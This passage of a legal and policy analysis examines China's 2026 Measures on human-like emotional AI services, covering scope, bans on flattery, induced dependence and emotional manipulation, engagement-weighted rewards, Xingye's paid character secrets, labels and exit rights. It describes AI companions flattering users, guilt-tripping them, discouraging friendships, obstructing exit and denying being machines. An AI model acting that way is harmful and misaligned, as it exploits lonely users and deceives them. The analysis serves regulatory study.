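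Dong and Wang's other objection is about who has to comply. One company may train a model, another may rent it and write the characters, and a third may put the result in a toy. The Measures use the word "provider" throughout, and Article 11's rules on pre-training seem to apply to model developers that may never deal with users. Dong and Wang would distinguish direct providers, which serve users, from indirect providers, which supply models, interfaces or other key technology.

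An indirect provider's responsibility would depend on what it knew and could control. A developer that sells general access to its model would normally be responsible only for lawful training, basic safety and technical risks. If it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model for a high-risk companion app and did nothing to limit the risk, it could be liable to the extent of its fault. The developer would also have to ban emotional manipulation in its terms of service and be able to restrict or cut off a customer whose app posed a significant risk.

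This division is sensible because the company that writes a persona and decides when it sends messages has far more control over the relationship than the company that trained the model. But it would create disputes over what a model developer should have known. If a customer sends a developer thousands of requests that begin with a description of a devoted boyfriend, the developer can hardly claim not to know how its model is being used, but it may not be reading those requests.

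### The missing standard

A TC260 standard could settle some of these questions, but by late November 2026 there was no sign that the committee had published the one it was planning. On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, listed supporting standards among the work still to be done (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, Economic Information Daily, 2026). On 26 November, Ma was still asking how standards should turn the rules into parameters engineers can test, and whether those standards should apply to the base model's developer, the company that fine-tunes it, the operator or the device maker.

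The industry ministry has published a 2026 framework of standards for humanoid robots and other AI with a physical body. 段, 王 and colleagues say it addresses physical safety issues such as collisions and emergency stops, so the framework doesn't help identify emotional interaction. For now, companies have only the text of Article 2 and whatever regulators tell them directly.

### Hard cases

The table applies Article 2 and Hong's test to seven services, on the assumption that a language model's ability to pick up emotion from text counts as active recognition.

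| Service | Deciding element in Article 2 | Do the Measures apply? | Emotional interaction on Hong's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory, in which a user confides nightly | Sustained emotional interaction | Unclear, probably not | Yes, during those conversations |
| Tutor with a warm persona | Sustained emotional interaction | Not if it keeps to lessons | Yes, if it adapts to the pupil's mood |
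| Customer-service bot | Sustained | No | Yes, if it responds to anger |
| Role-play story game | Emotional interaction | Depends on how characters treat the player | Depends on whether they respond to the player's mood |
| Companion robot | Simulated person | Yes, if it talks like a person and keeps the user company | Yes, if it adapts to the user's mood |
| Foreign app reached from China | The public in mainland China | Disputed | Yes, if it is a companion |
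| Model that a user runs at home | Provided to the public | No | Yes, if it acts as a companion |

The general assistant is the most important case because it has the most users. Suppose a man tells an assistant about his divorce every night, and it remembers the details and asks how the hearing went. He is getting emotional support over a long period. If that counts as sustained emotional interaction, the exclusion for work assistants no longer protects the provider. The provider could reply that it offers a tool and that the man has turned it into a companion. Article 2 regulates what a company provides, which favours judging the product by its design rather than by one customer's habits. On Dong and Wang's list, the assistant has continuity, a focus on the individual and emotional reach, but its main purpose is still to complete tasks.

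The companies behind Doubao and Qwen removed custom companions on the day the Measures took effect but kept their general assistants, which also suggests that the Measures don't cover general assistants. Sang links the removals to long-term memory and role-setting, which together can produce sustained emotional interaction. An assistant with memory but no assigned character has only one of these features, so it is probably outside the Measures. This argument is weaker if the company gives the assistant a name and a life story, or advertises it as someone to talk to at night.

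An AI tutor that praises a girl for finishing her fractions is providing education, even if it has a cheerful name and a warm voice. It comes closer to companionship if it remembers her quarrel with a friend and brings it up every evening after the lesson. Geopolitechs suggested that such cases would depend on the purpose of the interaction, the design and the depth of the relationship. Hong's test could cover the tutor much earlier. If the software notices that the girl is frustrated and gives her an easier problem, as good teachers routinely do, it has recognised an emotion and changed its output, which is enough to meet the test.

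Customer-service bots are the clearest example of why continuity matters. When a customer is furious about a lost parcel, a well-designed bot recognises the anger, changes its tone and apologises. It may meet all three of Hong's criteria, but the conversation ends when the parcel turns up, so Article 2 rightly excludes it.

Role-play games are harder to classify because Article 2 doesn't mention them. In a detective story, a suspect may weep, lie and plead with the player for an hour. The suspect simulates a person, but the emotions are part of the plot, and the game doesn't offer the player care or companionship. A romance game whose hero remembers the player's bad day at work and sends her a message at bedtime is much more likely to be covered. Calling it a game would not exempt it, since games are not among the listed exclusions. Hong's test makes a similar distinction because it depends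 on whether the service recognizes the user's emotions, and a character can act out a scripted tragedy without doing so.

Article 2 applies in the same way whether or not a service has a robot body. 段, 王 and colleagues use children's companion toys as a typical example of a physical product that can interact emotionally, but note that users may become just as attached to a text or voice service. A body adds the risks of physical harm and of recording people in their homes, which other rules have to address. A robot that chats with an elderly man every day and asks after his health is covered. A robotic cat that only purrs probably isn't, even if its owner loves it, because it doesn't communicate like a natural person. Dong and Wang would list AI pets expressly, which might extend the rules to the cat.

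Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover foreign apps. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese companies and that its wording could include services supplied from abroad to people in China. The final text keeps that wording. Latham & Watkins think the Measures are unlikely to reach offshore providers because, unlike the generative AI measures, they do not expressly apply to foreign providers. The case for coverage is stronger for an app that takes payment in yuan and advertises to Chinese users than for an American website that a student in Chengdu finds but that never sought Chinese customers. Even if Latham & Watkins are right, a foreign companion app could be subject to the generative AI measures. It would also have trouble getting into a Chinese app store, since Article 25 requires the stores to check the safety assessments and filings of companion apps.

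The most intimate AI companion may be one that runs on the user's own computer. A user can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has released its trained parameters), write a persona for it and talk to it for years. The Measures don't apply to him because he provides nothing to the public. If he puts the character on a public website, he probably becomes a provider, although the final text no longer expressly includes individuals. The model's developer supplied the technology but neither wrote the character nor runs the service, and the Measures don't make clear whether it has any duties.

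## Emotional dependence, flattery and manipulation

The Measures allow AI companions to be affectionate. For example, an adult can have an AI girlfriend that remembers his birthday and asks about his day. According to 段, 王 and colleagues, the rules target only the use of simulated emotion to manipulate people improperly, not emotional expression or a human-like image. Article 8(5) deals with flattery and dependence, Article 8(6) with manipulated decisions, and the second paragraph of Article 10 with the goals a provider may pursue.

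### What each clause prohibits

| Clause | Conduct | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(5) | Catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction | Damage to the user's real relationships | None stated |
| Article 8(6) | Emotional manipulation or similar methods | An unreasonable decision, and harm to the user's lawful rights and interests | None stated |
| Article 10(2) | Setting a goal for the service | None required | Replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction or dependence |

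The text of Article 8(5) supports the reading that a regulator has to show damage to relationships. All three versions consulted include that damage in the violation, though they connect its parts differently. The Chinese wording, as Economic Information Daily gives it, lists excessive catering to users and inducing dependence side by side, then adds the damage after a comma. Latham & Watkins join the parts with "and", while シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation makes catering the means by which the provider induces dependence. Dong Bihui's Zhejiang Daily commentary, *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), leaves out the damage and presents catering and inducement as red lines in themselves. A cautious provider might prefer to follow that stricter reading.

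The difference between the Chinese and Japanese wording matters for an app that never flatters its users. Suppose a character sulks whenever a user mentions going out, and the user gradually stops seeing her friends. The character has induced dependence without catering to her. The Chinese wording can cover this because it lists catering to users and inducing dependence as two acts, but the Japanese wording probably can't.

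The app must also have caused the damage, which is hard to prove. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying points out that mental health crises usually have several interacting causes, including the person's own vulnerability and surroundings. The same is true of a broken relationship. If a woman falls out with her sister and then spends her evenings with a companion that takes her side, the quarrel may have caused the heavy use, or the companion may have prolonged the quarrel. Chat logs would help, since they would show whether the character encouraged the break.

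Neither clause of Article 8 mentions intent, so a provider could be in breach if its algorithm learned by trial and error to guilt-trip users, even if no employee wanted users to become dependent. But "induce" implies that the service did something to cause the dependence, so a provider isn't in breach merely because someone grows dependent on a restrained character.

A breach of Article 10(2) requires a prohibited purpose but no damage, so a regulator could apply it before anyone is harmed. The purpose will be hard to prove, because a company is unlikely to write in a product plan that it wants to replace users' friends. The evidence is more likely to be indirect, such as bonuses tied to time spent in the app, or a test of two personas after which the company kept the one that users found harder to leave. The same paragraph requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, guide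 users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove a platform has met its responsibilities. Regulators should also check whether the product's design encourages endless interaction and strengthens dependence.

The CAC rewrote these provisions between the draft and the final text. In Huanqiu's copy of the draft, the list of banned activities mentioned neither flattery nor dependence. The draft's Article 7(4) covered false promises that seriously affected users' behaviour and services that damaged social relationships. Article 7(6) prohibited leading users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps", and did not require harm. The final text therefore adds flattery and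 dependence to the banned conduct but makes manipulation harder to prove.

The wording for the forbidden aims also changed, from "design goals" in the draft to "service goals", and "deployment" replaced "design" in the list of stages at which a provider must ensure safety. The new wording better fits aims that a company adopts after launch, such as a sales target, but it gives regulators a weaker basis for examining choices that engineers made while training the model.

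### Dependence, attachment and heavy use

The Measures don't define emotional dependence. Dong Bihui describes some users as showing typical symptoms of addiction: preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. These symptoms are a reasonable starting point for a definition because none of them is measured by hours of use alone.

Attachment becomes dependence when the person can't cut down, is distressed without the AI, or lets other relationships lapse because of it. A writer who spends five hours a day on a role-play story is a heavy user, but she isn't dependent on it if she drops it without difficulty when friends come to stay. Chen Xiulan's daily chats with her smart speaker are a habit, and apparently a pleasant one. The student who confided in a fictional criminal profiler may well have been attached to the character, but it did not replace her friends. Zhai, the Teresa Teng fan, comes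 closer to dependence, though two remarks to a newspaper aren't enough for a diagnosis.

Software measures hours of use well but other signs of dependence poorly. Zhang Ying observes that a user who discusses philosophy at length and a user who has become emotionally dependent may look similar in the behavioural data. A provider could ask users whether AI is disrupting their lives, which is a more useful measure than screen time. Dong Bihui cites a similar survey of more than 40,000 local pupils by a team from Wenzhou Kangning Hospital, which found that overuse of AI affected normal life for about 13% of them. However, the figure covers AI in general, and some of these pupils may have been relying on it for homework rather than company.

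The draft would have required providers to assess how dependent each user was. The final text drops that duty, but Article 18 still requires a reminder when a provider finds that a user is becoming over-dependent, and Article 10(2) requires providers to be able to warn of the risk. Providers therefore still need some way to recognise dependence, although no one has specified what signs they should look for.

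### Flattery, persuasion and selling

Dong and Wang treat catering to users as a design choice. A provider tunes the system to favour replies that match what the user believes and likes, because such replies make people stay longer and come back. The system then learns from the user's behaviour and gets better at producing these replies. AI researchers call the resulting tendency to agree and flatter "sycophancy".

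The word "excessively" in Article 8(5) leaves room for ordinary kindness. If a man complains that his wife forgot their anniversary, an AI companion can say that this must have hurt, and even agree that she was thoughtless. It caters to him excessively if it agrees with every complaint for months, never raises her side, and tells him that she doesn't deserve him.

A mother told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that her young son became angry when another parent warned him to be careful while he was playing near the edge of some steps. She blamed an AI that had always gone along with whatever he said. She may be wrong, since small children often resent such warnings anyway, but Article 8(5) addresses the mechanism she had in mind.

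The Measures do not define manipulation either. One useful way to distinguish it from persuasion is to look at what influences the user's decision. A companion that recommends a savings account and explains the interest rate gives the user a reason he can check. A companion that advertises a coat for 300 yuan is selling something he can decline. But if the companion says she would feel unloved unless he bought her the coat, the pressure comes from the relationship rather than the coat. 段, 王 and colleagues read Article 8(6) as covering improper steering of both spending and investment, and investment could involve serious sums.

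Manipulation violates Article 8(6) only if the user also makes an unreasonable decision that harms their lawful rights and interests. If the user dismisses a manipulative request and closes the app, the provider hasn't breached the clause, however crude the attempt. It is less certain whether the clause covers plain lying. The draft listed misleading information, but the final text lists only emotional manipulation "and other means", so a regulator would have to treat a false but unemotional claim as one of those other means.

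### Rewards, personas and memory

These clauses affect how engineers train a companion. This training usually involves a reward, a score used to make the model give higher-scoring replies more often. Suppose a company uses the score *R = q + λt*, where *q* is a quality rating out of ten, *t* is the number of minutes the user stays after the reply, and *λ* is the weight the company gives to time.

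Suppose a lonely user writes at eleven at night. One reply suggests that he call his brother tomorrow and wishes him good night (*q* = 8, *t* = 1). Another offers more sympathy and asks a question (*q* = 7, *t* = 11). When *λ* is 0.2, the first reply scores 8.2 and the second scores 9.2, so training teaches the model to keep him talking even though the raters preferred the first reply. When *λ* is zero, the first reply scores higher, at 8 compared with 7.

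A positive *λ* doesn't by itself violate Article 10(2), since almost every business wants its customers to come back and the article doesn't mention retention. But it would be strong evidence of a forbidden goal if the company also knew that the extra minutes came from its most isolated users. Chen Liang, who heads the school of AI law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, predicts in Economic Information Daily that the Measures will push companies away from maximum immersion and "stickiness" towards interaction with healthier limits.

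Setting *λ* to zero wouldn't remove flattery if the people rating quality enjoy being flattered. Dong and Wang cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, for experimental evidence that agreeable replies can affect people's willingness to repair or maintain their relationships. A provider that takes Article 8(5) seriously would therefore need raters who consider a reply's effect on the user's life as well as how pleasant it is to read. It could also use the negative sampling mentioned in Article 11, with examples of characters disparaging a user's friends.

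Personas are easier to check than rewards because they are written in plain language. A character description such as "jealous, hates it when you see other people" contains an instruction to damage relationships. Article 8 regulates the provider, so a company that runs the character has a weak defence if it argues that a user wrote the description. An inspector might still reasonably treat a melodrama the user clearly enjoys as fiction.

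Memory is a harder case because a companion that remembers a user is lonely on Sundays can use this to sell him something or to suggest that he join a walking group. The Measures don't limit how much a companion may remember about someone's emotional life. A provider that deleted all such memories would find it harder to notice that a user's conversations had grown longer and that he had stopped mentioning his friends.

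### The argument for the ban and the evidence

The case for these clauses runs as follows:

1. Agreeable companions make people emotionally dependent.
2. Dependence displaces contact with other people.
3. Duties on how companies design and run the service can prevent this.

The Cheng experiments support the link between agreeableness and dependence. But people can become attached to a chatbot that is neither very flattering nor very intelligent. In *警惕AI陪伴成为情绪刚需* (2026), an article in Guangming Daily, the media scholars Liu Shuliang and Chen Xi recall ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote more than half a century ago. It matched keywords and imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. If a program that simple could have this effect, some users will become attached to a companion even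 if its maker carefully removes the flattery.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence on displacement, from a 28-day trial conducted in collaboration with OpenAI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each of them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the beginning and the end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

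| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

These are sizeable shifts for about two hours and twenty minutes of conversation in total. The design also avoids the main weakness of the Chinese survey of schoolchildren, because the researchers chose the topics. The difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to come from lonelier people choosing to talk about personal matters.

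But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences people report may not match what they do, and the trial results they present don't show that anyone saw less of their friends. The shift in preference isn't necessarily harmful either. Someone who used to keep every worry to himself and now tells ChatGPT some of them has changed his preference without withdrawing from anyone. The trial also provides little evidence about whether flattery caused the shift, since every group used the same model.

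Other research has found benefits. Liu and Chen cite a report in which users of companion characters said they felt less lonely and more supported, and could express their feelings without judgement. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by De Freitas and colleagues titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. These findings are consistent with the trial, because relief from loneliness would lead a person to prefer AI the next time. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make the same choice more likely later. They say AI's attractions include constant availability and freedom from embarrassment. Neither is a defect that a regulator would want fixed.

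The claim that design duties can prevent the harm has the least support. In the trial, preferences shifted even though nobody asked ChatGPT to act as an emotional supporter. Only the group that avoided personal subjects showed little change, and a companion service can't avoid those subjects and still provide companionship. Shi and colleagues propose stronger measures, including no longer rewarding engagement in emotional conversations, limiting memory between sessions, and regularly prompting users to discuss the same worry with a friend. These ideas are sensible, but Shi and colleagues report no trial of them. Zhang Ying describes a system called SHIELD, in which a second language model monitors conversations as they happen for signs of over-attachment and violated boundaries. Such a system might stop a character from making things worse, but it would do less about a user who simply likes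 talking to the character.

The trial raises another problem for the Measures, which probably don't cover general assistants like ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues argue that people mostly stumble into emotional support while doing something else, such as drafting a tense email to a colleague. They cite a national survey in the United States in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such conversations make up around 3% of the total on general platforms. If the same is true in China, much of the influence that Article 8(5) is meant to limit takes place in general assistants.

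Zhang Ying makes a similar argument from a review of 71 news articles describing 36 mental health crises connected with chatbots. She writes that ChatGPT accounted for 71.8% of the known cases. No whole number of cases out of 36 gives that percentage, but 51 of the 71 articles does, so it probably measures press attention. ChatGPT would get a large share of coverage anyway because so many people use it. The review does show that serious cases occur outside companion apps, but not that general assistants are more dangerous.

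This evidence justifies the ban on inducing dependence as a precaution, particularly against companies that set out to induce it. It gives much less reason to expect the ban to change the number of people who confide in AI.

### No number marks inducement

Zhang Linghan thinks the hardest part of the Measures is their vagueness about when a provider must act. In *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, she says there is no quantitative standard for deciding whether an AI has induced addiction, or whether a user's emotions have reached the point where a human should step in. Platforms that intervene too early annoy contented users, but if they wait they may breach the Measures.

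Providers can respond badly to this uncertainty. Zhang Ying mentions companies deliberately interrupting deep conversations or avoiding continuous storylines as a precaution. For example, an AI companion might change the subject twenty minutes after a man starts telling it about his father's death. Zhang Ying also thinks reliable detection would need behavioural monitoring, context checks and human review together, which many small developers couldn't afford.

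Regulators could limit how often a companion discourages users from seeing friends, leaving the app or consulting a doctor. This would be more practical than limiting users' hours, which would be a poor solution because forty hours a week might be ruinous for a student and harmless for someone who is bedridden. TC260 could extend its question-bank tests to companions. A tester would send a character 300 messages in which the user mentions such plans, and count the replies that discourage them. A limit of, say, 2% would allow six such replies.

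A test like this measures inducement without anyone diagnosing users or reading their conversations. It would miss influence that builds up over months, so regulators would still need to look at long conversations. Zhang Ying expects the first penalty under the Measures to show companies what counts as a violation. It may, but waiting for a penalty is slow, and makers of ordinary products would learn very little from one case about an extreme product.

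### A lonely adult who is better off

A hypothetical user, a man of 45, has moved to a new city to work nights in a warehouse, and his shifts make it hard to meet anyone. He talks to an AI companion for two hours before bed, and says he has slept better and drunk less since he began. He would be miserable if the app shut down. By most definitions, he is somewhat dependent on it.

His provider has probably not violated Article 8(5). The prohibition requires damage to real relationships, and he has lost none through the companion, even if it caters to him too much. Article 10(2) isn't a problem either, unless the provider aims to replace his social life. This result seems right, because banning the companion would take it away without giving him any new friends.

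But the harm requirement in Article 8(5) could also give the least protection to the loneliest users, who may be the easiest to make dependent. If a colleague invites a man with no friends to dinner and the character persuades him to stay at home, the provider could argue that there was no existing relationship to harm. A regulator could avoid this by reading "real relationships" to include those a person is still forming. The wording allows this, and a good case for testing it would be one in which the character had talked a user out of several invitations.

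Whether to intervene depends partly on how far one trusts the warehouse worker's own judgement. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) contrasts American laws, which mostly let users decide the form and extent of their intimacy with AI, with a Chinese approach that treats users in these relationships as vulnerable. The worker's report that he is better off would be almost enough reason not to intervene on the American view, but it counts for less on the Chinese view because a person being flattered into dependence might say the same thing.

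Dong and Wang propose that providers assess users before letting them use high-risk functions such as a customised romantic partner. They base this on finance, where firms assess a customer's risk tolerance before selling certain investments. A provider would set a risk level from questionnaires, age checks and signs in the user's behaviour, and repeat the assessment when that behaviour changed. Users could challenge the result before a human reviewer. Providers would generally adjust the service rather than refuse it, and could not use the results for commercial profiling or price discrimination.

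This approach can take users' circumstances into account, which a limit on hours can't do. But the assessment could easily backfire for the warehouse worker. Isolation and low mood would raise his risk level, and Dong and Wang would allow providers to restrict highly immersive functions for high-risk users who have nobody to look after them. He could lose part of the companion because of the same isolation and low mood that make it helpful to him. He would also have to give a commercial company a detailed account of his mental state. It would be better to leave the companion's functions unrestricted and check from time to time whether it is encouraging him to accept the dinner invitation.

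### Paying for a character's secrets

In July 2026, as the Measures took effect, Beijing Daily reporters tried Xingye, MiniMax's companion app, for *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). After more than ten exchanges with a new character, they received a message about a "system update" in which some new secrets had been recorded. When they tapped it, a notice said that a new document had appeared and invited them to see whether it was about them. Reading it cost 400 diamonds, the app's currency, or about 4 yuan (roughly 60 US cents).

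The reporters found similar offers throughout Xingye. A new look for a character cost 99 diamonds, the record of a declaration of love 200, and an "on this day" memory 350. Users could see a character's current status, private notes or secret forum account for 250 to 400 diamonds each. Southern Metropolis Daily tested companion apps including EchoMe and Zhumengdao in April and May and found that some charged users to unlock intimate scenes.

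The secrets are designed to exploit curiosity about what the character feels. Whether this is emotional manipulation is arguable. Ten exchanges are hardly enough to form a deep attachment, and serial novels have long ended their free chapters at a dramatic moment. But a reader of a serial novel doesn't think the hidden chapter might be about them. The app presents the purchase as a discovery within the relationship and, according to the reporters, shows the price only after the user taps to look.

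Article 8(6)'s other requirements would still make it difficult to apply. Spending 4 yuan on a piece of fiction isn't obviously an unreasonable decision, and it is hard to say which lawful interest it harms if the user receives what he paid for. The case would be much stronger if a user spent his rent money on one secret after another, or if a document advertised as possibly being about him had nothing to do with him. Under the draft, a regulator could have called the message an "emotional trap" without showing any harm, so the change to the final text probably turns a plausible case into a weak one.

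Article 8(5) doesn't fit well either, since buying a secret doesn't harm a user's friendships. Article 10(2) is more promising. A single paid message proves little about a service's goals, but dozens of them, placed where users are most curious about a character, suggest that someone designed the relationship to produce payments. A regulator could ask MiniMax how it chose the tenth exchange, and whether it had tested other points and found that they earned less.

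According to the company's prospectus, which Beijing Daily quotes, Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, had 1.39 million paying users between them in the first three quarters of 2025. In-app purchases and subscriptions brought in $7.56 million, or 40% of the two apps' revenue of $18.75 million. That is about $5.40 per paying user over nine months, enough to buy roughly nine secrets at the Chinese price. The average doesn't show whether some users spend much more, and Article 8(6) would matter most for those who do.

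Zhang Shule, an entertainment industry analyst, told the newspaper that companion apps are adopting the methods of games without being subject to game licensing or anti-addiction rules. He would let apps that need to charge sell clearly priced subscriptions after a review, and would suspend the "free to start, pay to unlock" model for those that push users hardest to spend. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than Article 8(6), because an inspector can check a payment screen without having to decide whether the user's feelings have been manipulated. Subscriptions would remove the company's reason to have a character withhold secrets until the user pays for them, but the company would still have an incentive to keep users attached, since it loses money whenever someone cancels.

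## Reminders, labels and the right to leave

The requirements in Articles 18 and 19 of the Measures are easier to enforce than the bans on dependence and manipulation, because an inspector can check most of them by using the app. Article 18 requires the service to interrupt conversations with reminders, and Article 19 lets the user end the conversation. The right to leave addresses a tactic researchers have found in popular companion apps. The case for the reminders is weaker, since most people who talk to an AI companion already know it is a machine.

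### What the service has to do

Article 18 requires a provider to label AI-generated content and take effective measures to tell users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation. If the provider finds that a user is becoming over-dependent or addicted, it must remind that user, in a pop-up or another conspicuous way, that the content comes from an AI. For every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time, in a pop-up or in the conversation.

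Article 19 requires providers to give users an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction or by similar means.

The CAC relaxed the reminder rules between the draft and the final text. Huanqiu's copy of the draft required a pop-up about the AI at first use and at every new login, but the final text does not. For users who reach two hours, the draft required a reminder to pause, while the final text requires only a reminder to watch the time. The final text also lets providers put this reminder in the dialogue, so a character could say, "We've been talking for two hours, and I don't want you to be tired tomorrow." This would comply, but it might also make the character seem more caring.

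The final text extends the right to exit to every service under the Measures and adds an express ban on prolonging the conversation.

These duties have three different aims: correcting a false belief about who is talking, breaking the user's immersion, and limiting time. Chinese commentary sometimes conflates them. For example, Zheng Qinghua, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that the two-hour reminder guards against confusion caused by human-like design, although a message about the time doesn't correct a user's belief about what they are talking to.

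### One evening, from seven to midnight

Suppose a 30-year-old woman opens a companion app at 7 p.m. and talks to one character until midnight, with a 20-minute break for dinner.

| Time | What happens | Duty | What the Measures leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | She opens the app | Tell her that she is dealing with an AI | How large the notice must be and how often it must appear |
| 8:00 | She puts the phone down for 20 minutes | None | Whether the break stops or restarts the two-hour count |
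| 9:00 | Two hours have passed | Remind her of the time, if the break doesn't matter | What counts as continuous use |
| 10:00 | She says she has cancelled on her friends again to stay in with the character | Remind her conspicuously that the content comes from an AI, if the provider finds she is becoming dependent | Which signs of dependence count |
| 11:00 | Four hours have passed | Remind her of the time again, if the break doesn't matter | What counts as continuous use |
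| 11:50 | She types "I'm off to bed" | Stop the service, if this is a request to leave | Whether an ordinary goodbye counts as a keyword |
| 12:00 | She taps the exit button | Stop the service promptly | Whether the character may message her afterwards |

If the dinner break only pauses the count, the reminders come at 9:20 and 11:20, but if it restarts the count, she gets one, at 10:20. A provider that restarted the count after every minute of inactivity might never have to send a reminder, because people often reply to a companion between other tasks, as they would when texting a friend. She could also spend 100 minutes in each of three apps, five hours in total, without any provider seeing two hours of use.

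Her goodbye at 11:50 is harder to classify than the tap on the button. An app could treat common farewells as requests to leave, but in a role-play story "goodbye" may be part of the dialogue, and closing the app would be a mistake. A sensible compromise would be for the character to say good night while the app displays an exit button. A pop-up asking whether she really wants to leave would be riskier for the provider, particularly if it appeared more than once.

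If a user has already left when an AI character messages her to say it can't sleep without her, the message doesn't obviously obstruct her exit. It would be better evidence of a goal that Article 10(2) forbids.

### Labels that users can't see

The Beijing Daily reporters who found Xingye's paid secrets in July 2026 also looked at the AI labels on dozens of characters. The label was a line of small, greyish-white text on the character's picture, almost invisible against some backgrounds. They saw no other AI notice once a conversation had begun. They thought a user absorbed in the chat could easily feel that a real person was replying.

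Jiang Han, a senior researcher at the Pangoal Institution think tank, told the newspaper that some platforms deliberately use small, pale lettering to keep users. A label that people can't read is hardly an "effective measure" under Article 18, and the 2025 labelling measures already required visible marks. Regulators could fix this fairly easily by setting a minimum size and contrast.

But a readable label may not change how people respond to the character. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for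 and the order to hide its persuasive aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot either. Of those who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. It probably made little difference because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, as 98% to 99% of each group said. Disclosing the instructions, by contrast, cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points.

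The experiment involved a few messages about public policy, so it can't show how a label affects a relationship that has lasted a year. Its participants were also adults taking an online survey. A small child with a talking toy, or an older person with dementia, may believe that someone is there. A notice could correct that false belief, although a spoken reminder would probably work better than text on a picture.

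For everyone else, disclosing what the character is trying to do would be more useful. A companion app could tell users that a character has instructions to keep them talking or to offer them paid secrets. The Measures don't require this. Such a notice would have limits, because a model can learn through training to prolong conversations without any written instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclosure, and that a company could misreport its purpose.

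### Reminding a lonely person

Reminding dependent users again that the content comes from an AI may not help, because their dependence often doesn't come from a mistake about what the character is. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user said that talking to chatbots eased their loneliness even though they formed no actual connection with the chatbots.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media scholar Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders could do harm. They fear that the reminders will worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The Independent explains that someone confiding a worry to a chatbot would also be upset by hearing how different and separate they are from the chatbot.

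Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper, published in February 2026, is an opinion piece, and the direct evidence of harm is thin. Another user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* described wanting to chat when feeling low, then remembering that the bot was "entirely fictitious" and feeling lonelier. That is one person's account, and no pop-up prompted the thought. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject all reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to find the best wording and test how reminders affect emotional dependence. New York and California also want companies to remind users, according to WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station. California's law sets a three-hour interval for minors.

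Until someone runs those tests, the wording should at least give the user something to do. Liu Xiaochun, an associate professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, suggested to Xinhua that users who confuse virtual ties with real ones should see the words "This is a machine, not a real person". She would also encourage them to spend more time with friends and family. The encouragement seems more useful than the reminder, but it could hurt a user who has nobody to call. The warehouse worker who talks to his companion after a night shift already knows that it is a machine, and a message about an afternoon walking group might help him more.

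Changing an AI's character may matter more than interrupting its conversations with users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared versions of an AI that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Its main measure of attachment was how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. Relationship-seeking versions increased this sadness and made people more inclined to rely on the AI and confide in it. Attachment peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so a company that only toned down its most clingy character could make users more attached to it.

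Yao Rong, who warned that pop-ups don't prove a platform has met its responsibilities, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that as conversations continue, children may care less about whether the other party is a machine and more about whether it responds and satisfies them emotionally. Reminders may therefore become less effective over time. He thinks a platform has to keep exercising care as the risk builds up, and that regulators should ask whether it acts effectively after finding a problem. They could start by checking what happens when the user closes the pop-up. If the character says, "Ignore that, you know I'm real," the app has shown the required reminder and then contradicted it.

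### Two hours, and the record of gaming limits

Adults can dismiss the two-hour reminder and continue for as long as they like, while minors face stricter controls, including night-time lockouts on some apps. The reminder also misses people whose use is frequent but brief. Someone who checks on a character 40 times a day for five minutes at a time spends more than three hours with it and may never get a reminder.

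The closest large-scale evidence comes from China's limits on video games, which are much stronger because they shut players out. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play online for at most 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined 7.04 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion player profiles in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, and covered the 11 weeks before and after the rule took effect.

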